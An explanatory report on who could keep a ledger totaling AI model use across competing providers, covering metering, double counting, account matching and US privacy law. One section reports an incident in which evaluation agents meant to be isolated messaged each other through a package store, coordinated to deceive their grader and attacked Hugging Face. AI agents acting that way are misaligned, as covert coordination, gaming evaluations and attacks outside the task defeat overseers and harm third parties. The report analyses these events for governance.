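# Who could keep a shared ledger of AI model use across competing providers

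## Why anyone would total AI use across providers

A shared ledger of AI use is a record, or a way of computing one, that totals a customer's or a model's use across competing companies. Businesses and individuals can buy access to AI models from several suppliers, and each supplier meters only what it sells. No company sees a customer's total use, and no government does either. That missing total matters to anyone who wants to limit AI use, watch for abuse or measure how much AI is used.

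The parties are easy to confuse because some companies play more than one role. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models and sells access to them. A cloud rents out computing power and often resells developers' models. A gateway routes a customer's requests to models from several developers. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over some or all of these companies. A provider is any developer, cloud or reseller that supplies AI use to customers, and a contributor is a provider that supplies figures to a ledger. The pooled total is the sum of all contributors' figures, and the keeper is whoever holds the ledger or runs the computation.

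Providers bill for text models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Their billing systems therefore already produce usage records, which list which account used which model, how much and when. These records are separate from content, meaning the prompts and replies. A ledger needs usage records or totals drawn from them, while most fears about a ledger concern content or the chance that its keeper will eventually ask for it.

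### The argument for a total

Most existing rules that count computation do so when a developer trains a model, before anyone uses it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the thresholds of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none attaches any obligation to later use. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation). Ansari regards the lack of rules on use as a growing gap, because a finished model becomes more capable when someone uses more computation to run it, by sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer.

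People have considered limiting AI use for different reasons. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools), argues that an agent cannot run without computing power, much as a human cannot live without food, so control over its resources gives leverage over what it does. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) offers a theory in which collaboration among AI systems creates a population threshold for takeoff, so the number of running instances would matter apart from the ability of each. Nobody has observed such a threshold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more practical motive in September 2026, when he called on developers to slow the pace of frontier AI. The law firm Holland & Knight lists the use of AI systems to improve AI systems among the things his proposal might limit, and such a limit would require someone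 to measure that use.

Whatever the motive, a limit on use fails if each provider counts only its own share. Suppose a rule allows any one customer 100 billion tokens a day, and a firm uses 140 billion. It buys 40 billion directly from developer A, 30 billion from A's model through cloud P, and 50 billion directly from developer B. The other 20 billion come from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that the firm runs on chips rented from cloud Q. Cloud P sees 30 billion, developer B sees 50 billion, and cloud Q sees the equivalent of 20 billion at most. Developer A sees 40 billion, or 70 billion if cloud P passes on its resale figures. Every provider can truthfully report that the firm is within the limit.

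Stricter limits at each provider do not fix this. If *n* providers each enforce the full limit *L* separately, a customer can use up to *n* × *L*, which is 400 billion for the firm's four suppliers. If each enforces *L*/*n*, or 25 billion, the total stays under 100 billion, but a customer who buys 30 billion from a single provider loses service despite being well within the overall limit. Only a limit on the total handles both customers correctly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar problem with rented computing power, where a customer turned away by one provider can split the work over several providers or jurisdictions. The total must also avoid double counting. If A and P both reported the same 30 billion, the total would come out at 170 billion.

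A limit on a model's use would rely on the same figures, grouped by model instead of by customer. A's model accounts for 70 billion of the firm's 140 billion tokens. Applying a limit to that model would mean adding those 70 billion to its use by every other customer on every cloud that resells it.

Tokens are a poor guide to how many instances are running, though. *Ecology of AI Agents* counts active AI systems and explicitly excludes machines, processes and calls to a provider's API. If models wrote all of the firm's 140 billion tokens, with each instance writing an assumed 50 tokens a second, about 32,000 instances would have to run around the clock. If nine tenths of the tokens were text that the models only read, the figure falls to about 3,200. So a cap on tokens limits the amount of work. Capping the number of agents requires a different count, which can be estimated from token records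 only to within a factor of about ten.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents acted together, an episode Amodei cited in his call for a slower pace. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, the runs launched tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. Many were mistakenly given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files and organised attempts to deceive the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.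 METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

The danger here lay in the number and cooperation of the agents, but they all ran in OpenAI's research environment on OpenAI's own models, so its own count would have been enough without a shared ledger. A ledger of customers' use would not have recorded these agents, because they weren't working for a customer.

OpenAI also had plenty of signals. According to its technical report on the incident, responders traced a June 27 alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert, on July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed the evaluations on July 7. Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems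 between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity only on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the report as an account of warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

The incident therefore supports totaling activity within a provider and having someone with authority review the result. A ledger across providers would be relevant if the 700 agents had instead run on accounts at several providers, each of which saw only one or two hundred agents and was not concerned.

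### Four purposes and the data each needs

Proposals for a total tend to conflate aims that need quite different data. Enforcing a cap best fits the word "ledger". To do this, contributors need an identifier that lets them recognise the same customer across providers, and up-to-date figures for each customer. The keeper only needs to learn whether the pooled total is above 100 billion, not the size of the total or any provider's share.

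The best-supported reason to total AI use across providers is to spot misuse that is spread over several of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that accounts banned by OpenAI had used ChatGPT to plan and other models to carry out the plans, and that Anthropic had flagged one of the actors OpenAI disrupted. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one or more hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The security company Gambit Security investigated, and SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands. SC Media attributes the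 attack to a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes it to a small group.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of such a division of labour. An app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps whose users mostly talked to AI personas without knowing it. Claude wrote the personas' messages, about 2.36 million in two weeks. A small model from elsewhere suggested replies for the human workers whom the studio mixed in with the personas, and an image model made the avatars. No single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to the other companies.

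A pooled total would probably have added little here. Anthropic could already see its 2.36 million messages, and the other models' share of any total may have looked small. The useful fact was that accounts at different companies belonged to one operation. Investigators find that out by matching identifiers of suspect accounts, which doesn't require totalling anyone's tokens.

Export control turns on who the customer is and how much computing power it can reach. The United States restricts shipments of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and a company there can rent the same chips at a distance instead. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, presents its November rule on remote access as a way to stop customers getting round the restrictions through data centers in third countries; the threshold in that rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim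 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, applies to one data center or a linked group and not to a customer's use of unrelated clouds. Tokens play no part. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have each cloud calculate a customer's compute from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

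A thousand accelerators (AI chips), each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization for a full day, perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Under the proposal, cloud providers would report such figures to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year.

Public statistics require the least information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a metric of how frontier developers divide their compute among training, experiments, internal use of their models, and service to outside customers. The metric doesn't require customers' names. A shift towards internal use could suggest that AI is doing more of the work of AI research. The paper rates the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, since companies probably track compute closely for their own budgets, and identifies sorting uses into categories as the main difficulty.

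| Purpose | Least data needed | How fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a cap | An identifier shared by all contributors, and each one's figure for the customer or model; the keeper need learn only "over" or "under" | Daily or faster |
| Spotting misuse spread over providers | Identifiers of suspect accounts that other providers can match, with the ground for suspicion; content only after a match, if at all | Within days |
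| Export control | Compute per customer, with the customer's ultimate parent company and its country | Twice a year, as proposed |
| Public statistics | Sums by model, sector or kind of use, without customers' names | Quarterly or yearly |

### The case against

A ledger that can enforce a cap can also be used for surveillance. Although usage records contain no prompts, they show when a law firm's workload jumped or that a newspaper ran a large job over a weekend. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) support oversight through computing power but list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial information and the concentration of power among its risks. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model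 gains* (2026) notes that critics of "know your customer" duties for cloud providers, which are modelled on banks' identity checks, judged them incompatible with privacy rules.

Sastry and colleagues suggest leaving small-scale computing out of any scheme. For a ledger, this works only if the reporting floor is low. Suppose that providers report only customers who use more than 45 billion tokens a day with them. If developer A doesn't count what cloud P resells, the ledger receives only B's report of 50 billion, and the firm appears to use 50 billion tokens a day instead of 140 billion. In general, with a floor of *f* at each of *n* providers, the ledger can miss up to *n* × *f* of a customer's use. With four providers, a floor of 5 billion would miss at most 20 billion and still exempt practically every individual and small business.

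That arithmetic assumes one account per provider. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese competitor, sent Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 900 a day per account. Anthropic is an interested party, but splitting use across accounts takes no special skill, and it defeats both a floor and a cap unless somebody links the accounts first. Ansari finds a similar limit in a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but this readiness holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and the users have low to middling capability.

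Cost is a weaker objection than it looks if the ledger holds only usage records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, clouds already collect chip-hours, chip types and power draw for commercial reasons. Every bill also includes token counts. The expense is in matching customers across different companies' records, which cover a great many small automated requests. Reading content costs far more. METR estimates that its investigation of around 1,300 agent transcripts and one message board used about $400,000 in AI model credits.

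The risk of theft is harder to address. A keeper with records from every provider would know which companies depend on which models and how fast their use is growing. That information would interest competitors, investors and foreign intelligence services. Anthropic describes criminals who breached one software company and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. A central ledger would expose its contributors' customers to the same risk, which is the main reason to ask whether anyone can compute the total without collecting the records in one place.

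The volume of AI use may not track its danger. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* finds it uncertain whether misuse that benefits from heavy computation, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, would reach a volume exceptional enough for a cloud provider to notice. Sastry and colleagues note that narrow models with dangerous capabilities may need little compute. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic could not tell whether the user's intent was benign or harmful. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a ledger would have recorded the modest number of tokens under the wrong name.

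This doubt mainly weakens the case for using totals to find misuse. It hardly affects the case for public statistics, which are meant to measure volume, or for export control, where the law sets the threshold in computing power. The case for a cap falls in between. A cap makes sense if large-scale use carries risks of its own, which is an assumption behind both the population theory and the worry about AI-driven AI research, but there is still little evidence for it.

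## What clouds, developers, gateways and payment firms can each see

The firm that uses 140 billion tokens a day leaves records with every company it pays. Those companies keep the records mostly to send bills and plan capacity, so they leave out whatever they don't need to know. Anyone building a ledger would have to start from these partial records.

### Clouds

A cloud can see different things depending on what it sells. Cloud Q rents chips to the firm, so it records how many of each type the firm held and for how long. It usually doesn't know which model ran on them. Cloud P sells ready-made access to developer A's model, so it has to know which model ran and how many tokens to charge for.

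*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account of clouds as record keepers, argues that companies renting out computing power could act as go-betweens for AI regulators by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying customers' claims and cutting off customers who break the rules. Keeping records is the least demanding of these roles because the companies already store usage data for billing, managing their hardware and checking that they deliver the service they promised. Governments could use the data to track AI's demand for computing power, link large users to real legal entities and trace responsibility after an accident. Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them. In many cases, a cloud would hold the data and release it only when the law required.

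A cloud should be able to use billing and basic hardware data to tell training from inference (running a finished model) and to total the compute a job used. It would need access to the customer's own code and data to learn finer details, such as what data the customer trained on. It would normally need that access to identify the model too.

This scheme covers too little to serve as a ledger of AI use. It was designed for customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and it excludes services that sell access to pre-configured models. Cloud P's resale business therefore falls outside the scheme, and the firm's work on cloud Q is probably too small for it. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI developers could escape the rules by splitting work among several clouds, and they call for clouds to standardise and aggregate their reports, so the scheme itself needs a ledger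 to work.

Clouds handle the billing for about half of Anthropic's sales, so their resale business is too big to leave out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), citing Anthropic's share prospectus, reported that the three clouds brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) gives the same 48% for January through September.

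Developers also rent chips from clouds on a huge scale, which makes chip records harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The rest went to training, research and internal use, and Anthropic runs all of this work on one shared pool. A cloud that hosts Anthropic sees a very large block of chip-hours under a single name, and can't tell from the bill alone how many of those hours served customers or which customers they served.

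### Developers

A developer has fuller records of its direct sales than anyone else: the account, model, tokens, time and content. Developer A has all of this for the firm's 40 billion direct tokens, but what it knows about the 30 billion sold through cloud P depends on its contract with P. When a cloud sells Anthropic's models, it bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. From such a payment, a developer can tell how much the cloud sold, but not who bought it unless the contract requires a breakdown.

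Anthropic's prospectus shows some of what a developer can count. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) puts Anthropic's metered sales at $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, or about 80%. A developer can also count the tokens used by flat-rate subscribers, but the subscription price doesn't depend on that number, so an outsider who saw every payment could not work it out.

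Developers also publish research on their own users, such as OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* and Anthropic's usage analyses. Because developers hold the prompts and responses, they can sort use by task, which a billing department cannot. But each company's research covers only its own customers, and neither company can tell how many people or firms appear in both sets of data.

### Gateways

A gateway is the closest thing to a working ledger, since one account there covers models from many developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a gateway to over 300 models from more than 60 providers. For each request, the researchers, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had a record of the time, the model, the provider that served it, the number of tokens in and out, and details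 such as whether the request involved tools. They did not see the prompts or replies.

OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and replies through an automatic classifier to learn what people used the models for. The classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returned a category such as programming or translation. OpenRouter included only users who had agreed to this in return for a discount, so the sample probably overrepresents people who care more about price than privacy.

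The study found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025, and that more than half of those models' use was role-play and storytelling. These findings describe OpenRouter's users, and over half of the platform's traffic came from outside the United States. Aubakirova and colleagues say their data exclude enterprise use, locally hosted models and companies' closed internal systems. They still call the platform a representative lens on the market, which is hard to reconcile with those exclusions.

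OpenRouter's share of the market is also small. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), a letter from a company that handles businesses' card and bill payments, gives the year's highest average price as $1.15 per million tokens. Even at that price, Anthropic's $13.1 billion of metered sales would amount to more than 11,000 trillion tokens in six months. OpenRouter's entire data set is about 1% of that, though it comes from an earlier and smaller market.

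The firm in the example doesn't use a gateway, so OpenRouter would have no record of it. If it used one, it would normally be missing from the developers' customer lists, because the gateway buys the tokens and bills its own users. Some customers instead bring their own key, so they send requests through the gateway but pay the developer directly. Aubakirova and colleagues left that traffic out of their cost figures.

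### Payment firms

A company that pays other firms' bills can see what they spend with all their suppliers, including suppliers that would never share data with one another. Ramp (2026) publishes a monthly AI Index based on the transactions of more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp looks for AI purchases in merchant names and in the line items of receipts and invoices. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses paid for some AI product, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

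The 43.8% and 40.6% add up to 28.5 points more than the 55.9%, so at least 28.5% of the businesses must have paid both companies. That is about two thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample. Neither developer could find this overlap alone. The January figures in Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) imply a minimum of only 8.6%, though Ramp has since changed its method. Buying from more than one developer is therefore common, at least among Ramp's clients.

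A payment record normally shows no detail beyond the amount. Ramp can see more when a client connects its AI accounts to Token Spend Management, which imports usage and billing data from the providers. Ramp's economists used this data to check whether AI agents were working around the clock. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If use were even through the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. But an agent started by an employee on Monday morning and then left to run would produce the same pattern, so the data is weaker evidence about autonomy than about working hours.

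Ramp's estimate of AI adoption is biased in both directions. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares its estimate of 50.4% with the US government's 18.9%. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI for any business function, while Ramp counts purchases. Ramp acknowledges that its clients are more tech-forward than most businesses, which raises its figure. Its count also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, which lowers the figure. These caveats are easily lost when others use the data. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), evidently based on Ramp's series, states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September.

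The figures can also change after publication. In May, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported from Ramp's index that 34.4% of businesses had paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% had paid OpenAI. Ramp then revised its method to capture more spending by large companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gave the May figures as 41% for Anthropic, up 2.5 points, and 39.5% for OpenAI, down 0.1. Those changes imply that the new method would have put April at about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, with OpenAI still ahead.

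Payment data can also change as late transactions arrive. In September, Ramp reported that the top 1% of firms had cut their monthly AI spending per employee from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, but warned that late transactions could change the result. Its index now gives $8,568 for August, so the decline may never have happened. Revisions of this size are acceptable in quarterly statistics but not in data used to enforce a daily cap.

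Login providers have a view similar to that of payment firms. Okta, which manages employees' logins for companies, ranks AI applications by the number of enterprise accounts (Okta, 2026). The ranking shows which tools companies have adopted but not how much they use them, because an account that sends one prompt a month counts as much as one that runs all day.

### The customer

The firm itself can see all four of its bills, and it can combine them with software such as Ternary's *AI Observatory*. This dashboard puts a company's cloud bills and its direct accounts with developers into one format. It would show the firm's spending with A, B, P and Q together, and its token counts where the source supplies them.

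Even this view is incomplete. According to Ternary, some cloud bills give only a combined charge or a quantity in another unit, and a missing token count does not mean zero use. OpenAI's usage data leave out the subscription fees for ChatGPT seats. Data arrive on each supplier's schedule, so the dashboard can send a budget warning but can't stop a request in real time. It also has no data on chatbots that employees pay for with personal cards.

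Whoever keeps the ledger could in principle ask customers for their combined totals instead of asking suppliers. Customers already have the data and would not have to reveal one supplier's prices to another. But a customer close to its limit would have a strong incentive to leave out a bill.

### Counting the same tokens twice

Adding up the suppliers' records gives a total of 170 billion tokens, which is too high because developer A's 70 billion already includes the 30 billion that cloud P resold.

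Ternary avoids this by recording the provider, meaning the platform that serves the use, separately from the publisher, meaning the company that made the model. For Claude bought through Amazon's Bedrock service, the provider is Bedrock and the publisher is Anthropic. The same approach gives the firm one row for each stream of tokens:

| What the firm buys | Who bills the firm | Who made the model | Tokens a day |
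|---|---|---|---|
| A's model, directly | Developer A | Developer A | 40 billion |
| A's model, resold | Cloud P | Developer A | 30 billion |
| B's model, directly | Developer B | Developer B | 50 billion |
| Chips for an open-weight model | Cloud Q, for the chips only | An outside developer | 20 billion |

The last column adds up to 140 billion. A keeper can group the rows by biller to see who supplied the firm, or by maker to see that A's model accounts for 70 billion, but must never add the two groupings together. The easiest rule for contributors is that only the company billing the end customer reports the use, so A would report 40 billion and leave the rest to P.

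The billing rule is harder to apply in longer supply chains. Suppose the firm bought the 30 billion tokens through a gateway, which bought them from cloud P. A, P and the gateway all have records of the same tokens, so adding their totals counts those tokens three times and gives 200 billion. Under the billing rule only the gateway reports them, but P must recognise the gateway as a reseller and leave out its purchases. If the customer brings its own key, the developer does the billing, and the gateway has to leave out traffic that it carried. Each contributor therefore has to know which of its customers are resellers, but a company that builds AI into its own software is both a reseller and an ordinary user.

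Counting both chips and tokens creates another overlap. A cloud that rents servers to developer B could report the chip-hours that produced the firm's 50 billion tokens, while B reports the tokens themselves. Converting the chip-hours into tokens and adding them to B's figure would count the same work twice, so a ledger must leave out chips rented to developers that report their own sales.

### Tokens, chip-hours and dollars

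Even without overlaps, the records use different units. The example assumed that cloud Q's chips produced the equivalent of 20 billion tokens, but Q would have great trouble working that out. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each of its trained numbers that takes part in processing that token. This gives

tokens ≈ compute (FLOP) / (2 × active parameters)

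In a day at 40% utilization, 100 of the chips from the export-control example perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. That is enough for a model with 10 billion active parameters to process about 173 billion tokens, so a customer could exceed a cap of 100 billion without using any other supplier. A model with 400 billion active parameters could process only about 4.3 billion tokens. Cloud Q's bill would be the same in both cases. Utilization adds more uncertainty, because both token counts fall by three quarters if it is 10% instead of 40%.

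Spending is no better a guide to token use, because prices vary widely between models. Among the models that Aubakirova and colleagues list, average prices ran from $0.036 per million tokens for a small IBM model to about $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. A payment of $1,000 could therefore buy about 28 billion tokens from the first or 29 million from the second.

Even if these differences average out across a large business, the average price changes quickly. In Ramp's token sample, spending in the week ending October 23, 2026 was 8.9% higher than four weeks earlier, while token use rose 37.1%. The average price for OpenAI and Anthropic fell from $0.76 to $0.56 per million tokens over the same four weeks. If a regulator had converted the cap of 100 billion tokens a day into a spending limit in late September, the limit would have been $76,000 a day, which by late October would have allowed 136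 billion tokens a day.

Payment firms can miss growth in AI use when prices fall. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that AI spending on Ramp rose by only 1.65% in October, while the price per million tokens fell by 21%. Someone who saw only the payments would think that AI use had stalled.

Ramp's figures also show how easily definitions can vary. Its October shares of spending and tokens imply that Anthropic's tokens cost about 7% more than OpenAI's. Its price table for the same week lists Anthropic's at $0.61 and OpenAI's at $0.46, a difference of about a third. Ramp presumably calculates the prices and the shares differently. Pooling the two sets in a ledger without accounting for that would introduce an error, even if every contributor's figures were correct.

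Chip spending is a poor guide to sales as well. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute at $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Estimating its 2026 sales from its compute bill and the old ratio would have given about a fifth of the true figure. Anthropic also uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so the amount of work done in an hour of chip time varies.

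Developers split text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce different counts. Many providers charge less for cached tokens, which represent text the model has already processed and can reuse. Ternary warns its users not to add cached tokens to input tokens, which already include them. If a firm sends 10 billion input tokens and 8 billion of them come from the cache, the total is 10 billion, not 18 billion. OpenRouter counts a model's hidden reasoning as part of its output, so a one-line answer may represent thousands of tokens.

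A ledger needs a fixed unit before anyone reports usage. For a cap, the most workable unit is probably the input and output tokens that the seller meters, listed by model, with cached tokens marked. The keeper could later weight each model's tokens if the rule concerned computing work instead of text. Chip rentals would need a separate limit in FLOP, because only the customer can convert chip use into a token count.

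### Matching accounts to one customer

In the example so far, all four suppliers know they are dealing with the same firm. In practice, A's account might be for the parent company, P's for a subsidiary in Ireland and B's for one of the firm's contractors. A dozen employees might also have signed up with their own email addresses.

Billing details are the obvious place to look for matches. Aubakirova and colleagues used them to locate OpenRouter's customers, but some customers pay through third parties or share an organisation's account, and large companies may put use from several regions on one bill. The same habits would cause errors in a ledger. A customer with several payers would look like several small customers, which would let it exceed the cap. Companies that share a payer would look like one large customer and could be cut off despite having done nothing wrong.

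The legal entity identifier is a firmer way to link customers across providers. It is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation, used mainly in finance. Each code has a public record that gives the entity's official name and address and, if the entity has reported them, its direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts. If A's customer and P's customer both supplied a code, a keeper could look up the Irish subsidiary, find its parent and add the 40 billion and 30 billion.

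The code works only for organisations that have one, and many private companies have never needed one. A joint venture between two equal owners may have no parent on record, because neither consolidates its accounts. Employees using personal accounts have no code, and a contractor's code identifies the contractor rather than its client. Ownership checks like those banks make can fill some gaps by identifying who ultimately owns or controls a customer. However, they usually cover only owners above a certain share, such as 25%, and don't show whom a company is working for.

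Someone also has to decide whether businesses with the same owner count as one customer. If they do, a conglomerate with 30 unrelated businesses could hit the cap even though none of them uses much AI. If each business counts separately, any firm can get a higher limit by setting up another subsidiary. For export control, the parent company is the natural unit because the concern is who ultimately benefits. A cap meant to limit a single large project would need evidence that the accounts are being used for the same project, which no company register contains.

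However, the number of customers to match may be manageable, since staff could check the ownership of several hundred large customers by hand. At Ramp's October price of $0.61 per million tokens, $10 million a year buys about 45 billion tokens a day from Anthropic, and only about 250 organisations spend that much with the company. A reporting floor of 5 billion tokens a day is about $1.1 million a year, so between 250 and 12,000 Anthropic customers would be above it. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of what its clients pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

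The largest accounts may need the most work, because a very large customer may be serving thousands of others. ITPro notes that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If a customer of that size makes AI software, its clients' use appears in Anthropic's records under the customer's name. Ramp found that the heaviest spenders buy from several suppliers, including companies that build specialised products on top of AI models. To complete a client's total, the ledger's keeper would also need usage records from those companies.

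### Open-weight models on a firm's own hardware

Every record described so far exists because the customer paid someone for AI use. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips pays no one for that use. The model's developer may know that somebody downloaded the file, and the chip seller knows it delivered the hardware, but neither knows how many tokens the firm processes.

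It is hard to tell from the available data how commonly companies run open-weight models on their own servers. OpenRouter found that open-weight models handle about a third of tokens, but that figure covers models that other companies host and sell through its gateway. Ramp's September letter estimates that only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI use open-source models, based on a count of customers of routing platforms such as gateways. Those platforms also sell closed models, so Ramp expects the true share among its clients to be lower. Both methods depend on a sale, so neither figure counts a company that runs everything on its own servers.

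When the ledger is used to enforce a cap, the gap matters most for the customers with the strongest reason to exploit it. Suppose the firm in the example buys its own chips and moves the 20 billion tokens from cloud Q onto them. The ledger's total falls to 120 billion, still above the cap of 100 billion. If the firm also replaces developer B's model with an open-weight one on its own hardware, the total falls to 70 billion. The firm is still using 140 billion tokens a day, and every supplier has reported correctly.

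## What privacy law allows providers to hand over

When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own chips, its suppliers have nothing to report. The suppliers have records of the rest of the firm's AI use, and privacy law determines much of what they may do with those records. Developer A's entry for the firm might give an account number, the parent company's name, the model, the date and 40 billion tokens. Suppose A, B, P and Q are willing to send such entries to a keeper every day. In the United States, whether privacy law allows this depends mainly on whether the keeper belongs to the government. In the European Union, it depends mainly on whether the entry concerns a person or a company.

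### The Stored Communications Act

By the 1980s people had begun to leave messages and files with outside companies, and the Senate Judiciary Committee worried that the Constitution might not protect this material. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) links the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to that worry. The Act applies to two kinds of company that serve the public, and one company can be both. An electronic communication service, such as an email provider, lets users send and receive communications. A remote computing service provides "computer storage or processing services", according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*.

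The Act separates the contents of communications from records about the customer. Under the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, a company may not knowingly give contents to anyone, public or private, unless an exception applies. The ban on giving out customer records covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity". Under a provision in the U.S. Code (2010) that is still in force, a company may give customer records "to any person other than a governmental entity".

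Developer A may therefore send its entry to an industry body or a trustee without asking the firm, at least under this Act. It may not volunteer the same entry to the Commerce Department. Reducing the entry to a single daily figure doesn't change that, because the ban covers any information about a customer, and a customer can be a company. A could probably give anyone a combined figure for all its customers, because that figure doesn't pertain to any particular customer.

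| What the provider discloses | To a private keeper | To a US agency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Only under an exception, such as consent | Only under an exception, usually a warrant |
| One customer's usage records | Allowed | Only with consent, legal process or another exception |
| A sum over all customers, without names | Allowed | Probably allowed |

The Act defines "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States. Read literally, it doesn't stop A from sending the firm's usage records to a regulator in London or Brussels, so a foreign agency would have easier access to them than an American one.

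The exceptions that allow disclosure to American agencies suit single cases better than a standing ledger. A provider may disclose records to protect its own rights or property, which could cover a report about a fraudulent account. It may also disclose them if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Neither exception covers a daily usage figure for an ordinary customer. A provider could disclose that figure with the customer's consent, which it could ask for in its contract, but a customer that planned to exceed a cap would prefer a provider that didn't ask.

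An agency can also compel disclosure. Under the U.S. Code, it can use a subpoena to get the customer's name and address, session times and lengths, the types of service used and the means of payment. "Types of service" might include the name of the model, but token counts are not on the list. To get those, the agency needs a warrant or a court order, and the order requires specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. A ledger would report on thousands of customers whom nobody suspects of a crime, so a US agency could hardly run one without a new statute.

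*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have clouds send their customers' compute figures to BIS or to accredited auditors. Under the Act, Cloud Q could send the figures to private auditors now, but BIS would need consent or a legal power that overrides the ban.

Auditors could then pass the figures on to an agency. The Act binds companies that provide communication or computing services to the public, and an auditor or trustee usually provides neither, so the Act would not stop them from giving or selling their records. Critics of data brokers have complained about the same gap for years. The ledger's own rules would have to close that gap. If an agency had set up the private keeper and directed its work, a court might also treat the keeper as an arm of the government.

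### AI services under the Act

Cloud Q clearly falls under the Act because it rents out processing to anyone who pays. Whether developers do is less settled, but *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that they do. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents of communications. By that reasoning, prompts and model replies are contents too.

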